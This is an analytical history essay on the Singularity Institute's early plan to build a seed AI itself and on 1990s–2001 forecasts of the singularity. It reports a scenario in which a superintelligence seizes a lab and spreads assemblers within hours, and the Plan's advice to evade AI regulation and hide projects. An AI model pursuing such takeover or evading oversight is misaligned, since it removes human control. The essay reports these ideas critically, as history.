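# Early singularity forecasts and the plan to build AI first: what histories of AI safety leave out

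## The Singularity Institute and the story told about it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. It is one of the oldest organisations in the field now called AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in the US state of Georgia in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, usually shortened to the Singularity Institute. It took its present name in early 2013.

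In the familiar account of the Singularity Institute's origins, a small group saw the danger of superhuman AI decades before most people took it seriously. The institute, now called MIRI, claims on its history page to have been "among the first to recognize" the invention of superintelligence as the most important and potentially catastrophic event of the century. It also claims to have been the first organisation to work on alignment, the technical problem of giving such a system goals that are good for people.

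The institute described itself differently on its early tax forms. American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, on which they state a "primary exempt purpose", the work that justifies their tax exemption. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that quotes the forms, the Singularity Institute gave its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky stated the same aim publicly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, when the institute gained charitable status in April 2001. He wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the program that would become the first AI to surpass humans. The purpose in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human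 intelligence has a positive impact, without specifying who will create it.

The two descriptions are compatible, since people can fear a technology and still intend to build it. MIRI's history page also has an entry for 2000 in which the founders set out to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. But the descriptions give quite different pictures of the institute's purpose. The early documents are also hard to follow without some vocabulary from the 1990s.

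### The founders' vocabulary

The founders used "Singularity" in roughly the same sense as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which technology produces minds of greater than human intelligence. He thought people's existing models of the future would stop working past that point. The institute's website in 2004 explained the name by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where present-day physics breaks down (quoted by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*).

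A feedback loop is the reason to expect a sudden break rather than just more progress. People improve their tools, but their brains stay much the same. Once a tool is a better inventor than its makers, it can invent faster than they could, and it can invent a still better inventor, which is faster again. Vinge credited the core of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and his optimism about it depended on the first such machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge doubted that a machine of this kind would be anybody's tool, and he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

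Yudkowsky expressed the feedback loop as arithmetic in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity", whose opening lines are reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. After one doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. When the economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage, Yudkowsky (1998) told a mailing list that it was only an illustration of positive feedback. He conceded that nothing justifies assuming that the doubling goes on for ever, and the sum also leaves out nanotechnology and any gain in intelligence rather than speed.

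The word "singularity" has since come to be used much more broadly. Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal site that it had a "much narrower meaning" when the institute began, and that his kind of singularity had little to do with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The loop would start with a seed AI, which Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passed human ability. Its makers would only have to write a program good enough at understanding and improving its own design, not one that already had human or superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with things no human had in fields from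 game-playing to chip design. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists seed AI as one of several paths to general intelligence. Another is to imitate the brain, using neural networks or evolutionary algorithms to build dozens of components and then piecing them together. A third is to start from a formal model of perfect intelligence and approximate it.

The institute used "Friendly", with a capital F, to describe an AI whose goals are good for humanity and remain so. Keeping those goals good is hard in a seed AI, because it keeps rewriting itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated friendliness as a matter of design, asking what features and cognitive architecture would produce a benevolent mind and how much an AI's psychology might differ from a human's.

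Molecular nanotechnology refers to hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky considered it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, mainly through weapons, and feared that it would arrive before AI. He also thought that very powerful "nanocomputers" would probably be among its first products, and that they might give a crude seed AI enough computing power to make up for its lack of intelligence through brute-force search.

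### The people and the mailing lists

Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, was seventeen when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" and twenty when he co-founded the institute. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He had proposed the institute in the *Plan*, with estimates of legal fees and notes on choosing a board, but wrote there that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder and that his main task was to write the core of the AI. Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, provided funding and incorporated the institute with him on 27 July 2000.

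Most of the discussion behind this took place by email, among people in several countries. Transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, met on the Extropians list. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains posts made to the list over two weeks in September 1998. It shows how small the circle was, since both Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, took part. Yudkowsky announced the *Plan* on the same list on the first day of 2000.

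Yudkowsky also started mailing lists. One, from March 1999, was for Singularitarians, people who think the singularity is desirable and work to bring it about. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out what that commitment involved. In February 2000 he started SL4, where subscribers discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank how startling ideas about the future are. The institute's staff later used SL4 to post drafts, announce appointments and report progress, so its archive is one of the better records of their thinking.

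### A short chronology

- March 1993: Vinge presents his essay on the singularity.
- November 1996: Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity*.
- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporate the Singularity Institute.
- About 2003: the institute completes a turn towards the problem of AI goals.
- 30 January 2013: the institute announces that it is now MIRI.
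- 2024: MIRI sets out a strategy centred on policymakers, the public and AI governance.

The *Plan* called for an open-source project and a whole AI industry to grow around it. Within months, by September 2000, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the document obsolete because he now thought that a private research team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources. He kept the original plan as a fallback.

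The institute was thinking about whether its AI would be benevolent before the turn of about 2003. Its stated purpose included the word "Friendly" from the beginning, and *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001. The turn was a change in Yudkowsky's view of the problem. According to Timelines, he realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI dates its decision to put most of its research into alignment to the same years.

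The Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013, though some sources give 2012. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, adding that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The December sale is probably why a later edition of Timelines has 2012 in its overview. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* gives February 2013, which fits the launch of the new website, since MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) appeared on 28 February.

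### Three beliefs and four kinds of foresight

Three beliefs in the early documents affect how the familiar account should be read. The founders expected a singularity within years or a few decades. They intended their own group, or a close equivalent, to build the first superhuman AI so that it would turn out well (the build-first aim). They also assumed that people would design and program its cognitive parts, which Yudkowsky expected to take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding". Such a system would be a hand-coded AI, unlike one that acquires its abilities when its makers train a large network.

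The dates in these documents include forecasts of when something will happen, targets for when somebody intends to do it, and deadlines for doing it in time to avoid some harm. The year 2010 in the *Plan* was a target. Yudkowsky set it to meet what he took to be a deadline, the arrival of nanotechnology, and wrote explicitly that it was not the most likely date.

How far-sighted the founders look depends on whether they are judged on the danger, the date, the technical route or the right strategy, because someone can be right about one and wrong about another. Good, for example, thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. None did, but his idea of an intelligence explosion is still standard in the field. He said little about the danger beyond his remark about docility, and Vinge complained that he had not pursued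 the "most disturbing consequences" of his argument.

Vinge and Yudkowsky disagreed about the route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge listed four: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Yudkowsky argued in the *Plan* that AI was the easier of the two. Both thought superhuman intelligence could come within decades, so the accuracy of their dates would not show who was closer to right about the route.

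Strategy is the hardest of the four to score, because two people might agree that superhuman AI is near, that it is dangerous and that a particular method will produce it, yet disagree over whether to build it first, persuade other builders to take care, or stop everyone. The institute has held each of these positions at some time. In the April 2001 announcement, Yudkowsky reported that it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects while planning its own seed AI. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

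## The dates forecast in the 1990s

People were putting dates on superhuman AI before the Singularity Institute existed, and most of them used the same calculation. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, compared that with the speed of current computers, and used the rate at which computers were improving to work out when the two would be equal. If B is the brain's speed, C is the speed of today's computers and T is the number of years computer speed takes to double, they will be equal in

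T × log₂(B ÷ C) years.

A computer a thousand times slower than the brain would need about ten doublings in speed to catch up, which would take about twenty years if each doubling took two years.

Computer speeds were easy to look up, but nobody knew B precisely. Vinge described how participants at an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines disagreed about it. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubled every two years, it would match the brain's in about 2012 under the first estimate and about 2058 under the second. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032.

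### Moravec's hardware dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. That ten-thousandfold drop in price over twenty years requires computing power per dollar to double about thirteen times, or once every eighteen months.

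The forecast supercomputer arrived on time. Vinge (2010) observed in *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, that computing had reached petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second). That is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

People disagree about whether Moravec also predicted AI for 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treated the passage as a forecast of strong AI in that year and used it as an example of a method that fails. He argued that the timing depends on three things, including progress in understanding cognition and algorithms, and that people can extrapolate only one of them, computing power, from a graph. Several commenters replied that he had misread Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts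 AI progress, skimmed the book again and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer within forty years. He also found what seemed to be a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, which would be 2038.

Moravec's date for a $1,000 computer to match the brain hardly changed between his 1988 book and his later work, usually dated to 1998. It was 2030 in the book and the 2020s in the later work. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his forecast after watching ten more years go by. The 2010 date was for a $10 million machine, so comparing it with the later date for a $1,000 machine makes the forecast seem to have been postponed by more than a decade. The commenter Gwern added that the later work has several trend lines, of which only the steepest reaches the brain by about 2020. According to Gwern, Moravec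 treated the hardware as a prerequisite and did not commit to how long researchers would then need to turn it into powerful AI.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence itself, which went further than Moravec's dates for hardware. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create it within thirty years, and in the body he wrote that they would actually create it in that time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore added calendar years, so that nobody could keep moving the thirty years forward: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

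His main reason was that hardware was steadily improving, and three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended largely on hardware. Broderick (2001) reports in *Excerpts from The Spike* that he again started from the growth in hardware per dollar when he lectured to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995. Having several routes gave him some further confidence, since if one failed, the others would still be open.

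Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is close to the range that most of the 1992 workshop gave for hardware parity. However, he did not think parity would be enough. He expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. This should put the event some years after parity, and if parity came as late as 2032, his window would already have closed. He did not explain how he got from the hardware trend to his two dates, so the window is best read as a judgement informed by the trend rather than a calculation.

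Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Single neurons might turn out to be very powerful computers, or the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right in their arguments against machine minds. In that case hardware would start to improve more slowly in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none of them would "wake up". If he was right, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work.

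By 2010 Vinge saw no reason to change his dates, and he repeated the range from 2005 to 2030. When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, he answered that, barring a catastrophe, it was still the most likely outcome for the relatively near future. He judged that hardware was following the path Moravec had projected in his later book.

### Yudkowsky's doublings and the year 2021

Moravec and Vinge extrapolated from progress made by human engineers. In Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", AIs take over the engineering, and computing speed then doubles at ever-shorter intervals that add up to four years.

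The example is startling even without infinitely many doublings. After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so the tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the four years are up. By then the AIs think roughly a thousand times faster than they did at the start. A physical limit on computing speed would rule out the infinite series but would still allow these ten doublings.

The argument is much more sensitive to the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each doubling needs r times as much thought as the one before. The successive doublings then take 2, 2(r/2), 2(r/2)² years and so on, and as long as r is below 2 they add up to

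4 ÷ (2 − r) years.

If r is 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years. If r is 1.5, meaning each doubling is 50% harder than the last, the total is eight years. If r is 2, the AIs' extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. If r is above 2, progress slows down.

The main question is therefore how hard further progress becomes, and Yudkowsky later treated it as open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that people with different views write down exactly what return they expect from investing in more intelligence. They could then check these expectations against history, including human evolution, Moore's Law and the progress of chess programs.

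The series gives the length of the explosion but not its starting date. To get a date, Yudkowsky went back to the brain calculation. Papworth reproduces the passage, in which Yudkowsky told readers to take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and wrote that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added in the next line, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

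It is unclear what was supposed to happen in 2021. If the numbers "match" when computers become as powerful as the brain, the four years begin in 2021 and the singularity comes in 2025. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives 2021 as the year of the singularity itself. Both readings assume that suitable software is ready as soon as the hardware is. AI Impacts also dates the calculation to 1996 but takes it from version 1.2.5 of the essay, so Yudkowsky may have added or changed the 2021 date in a revision.

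The philosopher Nick Bostrom also relied on hardware trends, but more cautiously. According to AI Impacts, he argued in 1997 that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the 21st century, and added in 2008 that he did not put the probability above one half. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also warned against extending the hardware trend very far. Bostrom thought Moore's Law would lose credibility long before computers reached any absolute physical limit.

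### How the date moved to 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a mailing-list correspondent, teased Yudkowsky about his changing dates. As Fehlinger remembered it, the singularity was first due in 2035, then in 2025, and now in 2008, before Fehlinger would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky did not dispute the earlier dates. He warned Fehlinger to keep up his mortgage payments, since the forecast range still went up to 2020, and explained why he now expected the singularity sooner.

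He had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second in his figures, so the brain has to run huge numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also take massively parallel hardware.

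In the brain calculation, that change, a factor of between one thousand and ten thousand, removes ten to thirteen doublings, or roughly twenty to twenty-seven years at two years per doubling. Subtracting this from 2021 gives a date between 1994 and 2001, so by his new estimate the hardware probably already existed and only the program was missing.

Yudkowsky believed he could supply the program. He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI, as the culmination of everything people had learned about programming. Now he wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. Estimates of how long this would take depended on his confidence in his own design, with no trend line behind them, so when the design came to nothing, the date had little else to support it.

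He also reported that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent. Finally, he had started asking how soon he needed to finish things for them to happen before the singularity. Someone who has to act before an event should plan for an early date even if a later one is more likely, so this question is a reason to choose an early deadline but not evidence that the singularity will come early. Yudkowsky also meant 2008 as a forecast, however, because he told Fehlinger that even 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

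In the same year, the institute published its best guess that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Reaching transhumanity meant passing human ability. The institute had by then condensed its plan for a seed AI into three stages, and the "final stage" was presumably the third. It added that, as always with basic research, the estimate was "only a guess" and "heavily contingent on funding levels".

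In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend, and shortly afterwards he set the *Plan*'s target of 2010. In the 2001 range, 2010 was among the most likely dates and 2020 was the latest.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, counts the 2001 estimate as a failed prediction. It is easier to score than most because the institute predicted that it would build the AI itself, and it had not done so by 2020. The condition about funding could excuse the failure, but only if the institute had said how much money it needed and by when. Yudkowsky now describes all his writing dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The old dates therefore shouldn't be taken as his present opinion, but disowning them doesn't change how accurate they were.

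### The dates side by side

The table marks each date as a forecast, a target or a deadline. For superhuman AI, "missed" means that no system had surpassed people across the whole range of intellectual work by that date, which is a strict standard.

| Author and year | Date as worded | Event | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | "before 2010" | A $10 million supercomputer performs ten trillion operations a second | Forecast | Met |
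| Moravec, 1988 | Within fifty years | Machines surpass people in every important way | Forecast, on Kokotajlo's reading | Open until 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | "during the next thirty years" | People create greater-than-human intelligence | Forecast | Missed in 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993, repeated in 2010 | "surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | The same | Forecast | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 or a later revision | "the numbers match in: 2021" | Computers equal the brain, or the singularity occurs | Forecast | Missed if it means the singularity; otherwise not scorable without an agreed figure for the brain |
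| Bostrom, 1997 | First third of the 21st century | Superintelligence | Forecast, as a plausible date | Open until about 2033 |
| Moravec, 1998 | "2020s" | A $1,000 computer equals the brain | Forecast | Open, and depends on the figure for the brain |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020, "most realistic estimate" | A seed AI transcends | Forecast | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | "no later than 2010" | Transformative nanotechnology | Forecast, from which he derived a deadline | Missed |
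| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2010, "with 2005 being preferable" | His side completes a seed AI | Target, set to meet a deadline | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | Well before 2025 | The singularity | Forecast | Missed |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | The institute's own AI passes human ability | Forecast | Missed |

None of these statements came with a probability at the time. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that almost nobody in 1999 was attaching probabilities to such dates. Vinge's "surprised" might mean one chance in five or one in fifty, so even a clear miss would not show how wrong he had been.

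### What would count as a singularity

The statuses in the table depend on what counts as the singularity, and people use the word in different ways. The glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists meanings ranging from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea, gave separate dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045). If human-level AI arrived in 2029, someone who used "singularity" to mean human-level AI would say the singularity had happened, while Kurzweil would say it was sixteen years away.

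Yudkowsky used two definitions of the singularity in the *Plan* alone. What he called the "old definition" was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The definition he used as a goal also required at least one smarter-than-human being to be powerful enough to head off catastrophe and lead the way from there. A superhuman AI confined to a laboratory would meet only the old definition.

Vinge's standard varied too. In 1993 he asked for "greater than human intelligence", and in 2010 for the far more demanding creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He was also willing to count people working closely with computers, and thought in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If that were enough, the singularity had happened before he gave his paper, and his forecast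 was too late. He clearly meant something more, but he did not say how much more.

AI in late 2026 falls between the loose definitions and the strict ones. The leading systems do much mathematics, programming and other written work better than most people and many specialists, and AI companies use them for a growing share of the research on their successors. People still set the direction of that research, and no developer has shown that its system surpasses people in every intellectual and creative dimension. One could argue that Vinge's forecast came true within his window under a loose definition, but the event has not happened under the definition he gave in 2010, and the window runs until the end of 2030.

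A sudden singularity would be easy to date, with little need for a definition. Vinge expected an "exponential runaway" that might end the human era within a month or two of the first superhuman machine. If machines instead overtake people gradually, in one kind of work after another, the date will depend on which kind of work one counts.

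## Why the institute set out to build AI itself

The target year of 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity* came from an argument about weapons. Yudkowsky called the *Plan* an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he wanted to change the future rather than predict it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Molecular nanotechnology is the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.
2. Somebody may develop it by about 2010.
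3. A mind smarter than any human could prevent the catastrophe.
4. AI is the easiest way to create such a mind.
5. Singularitarians should therefore build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

The conclusion also depends on the AI being less dangerous than the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky worried much less about the danger from AI in 1999 than he did by 2003.

### Choosing between futures

Yudkowsky called his method "navigation". A navigator gives each possible future a value, estimates how an action would change the probability of each one, and picks the action with the highest total of probability times value. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity.

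He did not work out which action is better. That depends on the value of futures in which neither the Singularity nor war has happened yet. If the Singularity is worth 1, war 0 and an undecided future R, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2R and the second is worth 0.45 + 0.35R. The second action, which has the lower risk of war, is better only if R is more than a third.

Yudkowsky's other beliefs imply a low R. He thought the present state of the world could not last, and that people would eventually either blow themselves up or "invent better minds". An undecided future is then worth only the chance that the better minds come first. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, which makes that chance small. Someone who agrees should choose the first action and accept a greater risk of war for a better chance of the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that he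 had never used the arithmetic itself, only rough comparisons, but his case for haste follows the same reasoning.

### Why he feared nanotechnology

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, an email to a fellow list member named den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated how soon other inventions would follow the first assembler, a machine able to build things atom by atom. He expected self-replicating weapons after three months and spaceships after six. Defences against "grey goo", replicators that run out of control by accident, would take a year. A working lunar colony would take two years, and uploading, copying a human mind into a computer, would take four. He thought nobody would ever find a defence against replicators designed as weapons. On this schedule, people would have no spaceships to escape in for three months after the weapons appeared, and no lunar colony to escape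 to for nearly two years.

His political reasoning started from Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers. He thought that if Zyvex succeeded, the US government would confiscate the technology. The company could prevent this only by hiding the technology until the company was strong enough to fight the government, which he considered unlikely. The government might then conquer the world or try to keep its discovery secret. If the secret got out, another country might launch a nuclear strike before it was too late. He thought this would end "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar".

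In the *Plan* he also wrote that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into war in any detail. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write.

The forecast of extinction therefore rested mostly on a general rule, which he stated to den Otter: "Technologies with military potential are *always* used." Nuclear weapons fit the rule only partly, because the United States used two in 1945 but nobody has used one in war since. Nobody has been able to test the rule on nanotechnology, because nobody has built an assembler.

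Den Otter asked why, if nanotechnology was so dangerous, Yudkowsky did nothing to hinder it. Yudkowsky replied that he could not prevent its development and could only discourage the people he had influence over, who were probably the least bad people to have the technology. He also thought sabotage would invite retaliation against AI researchers.

### Why 2010 was a deadline

Yudkowsky measured the distance to each technology in "CRNS" time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year in which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. The *Plan* has these dates:

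| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2012, revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults whose brains have been altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky expected the danger from nanotechnology in 2010 and, without extra effort, AI in 2020, so the AI had to be ready ten years sooner. He therefore wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date, but is the probable deadline", and warned that his side couldn't count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

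His preference for 2005 follows from his uncertainty about when nanotechnology would arrive. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. If he split the remaining 35% equally between earlier and later dates, its chance of arriving before 2007 was about one in six. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier, so an AI finished in 2010 would have had no better than an even chance of being first. Elsewhere in the *Plan* he wrote that the real deadline looked more and more like 2005, and that meeting it was not impossible but "damned tenuous".

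The evidence for these dates was mostly recent news. Researchers had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and made chemical bonds by pushing atoms together mechanically. Governments or companies had announced large investments, and Drexler had told *Wired* in 1995 that he expected nanotechnology in 2015. In another 1999 essay, which Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest thing people could manipulate, with a line that reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He set that date aside because the graph was older than the microscope that had moved the xenon atoms.

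The same essay argues that 100K of information from the future, specifying the right protein, would give people nanotechnology overnight. If this is true, people lacked knowledge rather than equipment. But that doesn't show how long they would need to discover that knowledge, which could be five years or a hundred.

This forecast is easier to judge than Yudkowsky's dates for AI because he attached probabilities to it. He gave only a 5% chance that nanotechnology of this kind would arrive before 2002, arrive after 2020 or never arrive. It still has not arrived. The forecast was conditional on no singularity coming first, and none did, so it failed. Garfinkel also counts the related guess of "no later than 2010" as a failed prediction. He understands the fear of nanotechnology to have been a substantial part of the justification for founding the institute, and the *Plan* supports this.

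### What the superhuman mind was supposed to do

Yudkowsky considered two other responses to the danger. One was "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal in *Wired* in 2000 that everyone give up the technologies. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected that Joy kept writing about what "we" must do, as though humanity were united enough to do it. If some countries stopped, others would ignore the ban and finish first.

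The other response was government regulation. The *Plan* advised supporters to resist any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, by moving the project to Australia or China or, if necessary, going underground. Yudkowsky later added that legislators would probably pick rules that sounded reassuring but did not work.

He wanted a superhuman AI to develop nanotechnology before anyone else did. *Creating Friendly AI* called such an AI a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology safely and use it to guide humanity to whatever came next. He thought it might start by solving protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. It could then order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, which would be the parts of the first nanotechnological machines. The main delay would be waiting for the laboratories to deliver.

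*The next 100 months*, a mailing-list post from late 1999 about a Singularity Institute that did not yet exist, describes an even faster schedule. At ten in the morning, a new superintelligence takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and starts making an assembler. By eleven, copies of the assembler are spreading through the atmosphere. The Singularity happens all over the planet at two in the afternoon, with "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic."

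This idea has since been partly tested. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program by the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, but no one has built an assembler. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was thinking of a mind that could also invent the machines to build out of proteins.

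A more basic problem with the scheme is that an AI that can build nanotechnology in an afternoon doesn't remove the danger of nanotechnology. The AI now controls it, so the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Den Otter had already made this objection. He called a superintelligence an "infinitely more formidable weapon", because it would keep inventing new ways past people's defences, whereas grey goo is stupid and people can trick or avoid it.

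Yudkowsky replied that the extra power made no practical difference, since the victims would be dead either way. The difference that mattered to him was that "an AI can have a conscience". But he conceded that he might not be worrying enough, and that perhaps any technology that could save the world would be able to blow it up two years earlier.

Even if nanotechnology came first, his main plan was still to build AI, using a seed AI designed in advance and ready to run on the first nanocomputers. Other precautions in the *Plan* were survival stations in space and a store of knowledge about AI in Australia, where people might live through a nuclear war, so that survivors could try again to build AI.

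### Why AI looked easier than better brains

The CRNS dates alone don't make AI the best choice. Yudkowsky expected adults with more rational brains in 2015, and both AI and devices linking brains to computers in 2020. He thought unusually rational people might be hard to corrupt, but doubted that any government would give them ultimate power.

AI's advantage was that money and effort could speed it up. It needed programmers and computers, while brain research needed surgeons, hospitals and imaging equipment. In his email to den Otter, Yudkowsky added that an AI project would be easier to hide. People could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers, using encryption, but nobody could hide a laboratory large enough for uploading.

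Den Otter preferred uploading because he saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself. Uploading was too far off without nanotechnology, but he pointed out that if nanotechnology arrived in 2015, uploading would not take another twenty-five years. Yudkowsky agreed that it would take only about four years from the first assembler. The weapons would come after three months, however, so uploading would still be too late.

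The 2040 date for uploading had weak support. Yudkowsky had credited it to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. When den Otter said he could not find it there, Yudkowsky checked and found the paper was about mapping the brain's wiring, not uploading. He said he remembered seeing 2040 somewhere, and the date was still in the *Plan* five months later.

Yudkowsky wrote that creating a mind was the hardest intellectual task anyone could solve, and that it would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. In his view, Lenat's Eurisko was the only program whose designer had attempted a complete mind, and it "did pretty well". He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant there was no long record of failure to explain. But if only one person had tried in about fifty years of AI research, this could equally mean that almost nobody knew how to start.

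Yudkowsky's ranking has proved more accurate than his dates. By late 2026 AI systems could do a large share of the intellectual work that people do, but nobody had uploaded a human mind or produced a superhuman one by altering a brain. Developers built these systems without the architecture he had planned, and more than a decade after his deadline.

### From an AI industry to a private team

The first version of the *Plan* called for far more than one institute could do. When Yudkowsky announced it in January 2000, he said that open-source development, in which anyone can read and improve the code, would "spark the creation of an AI industry". He argued that a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and that a group working alone would use up its money on basic tools and a few simple algorithms.

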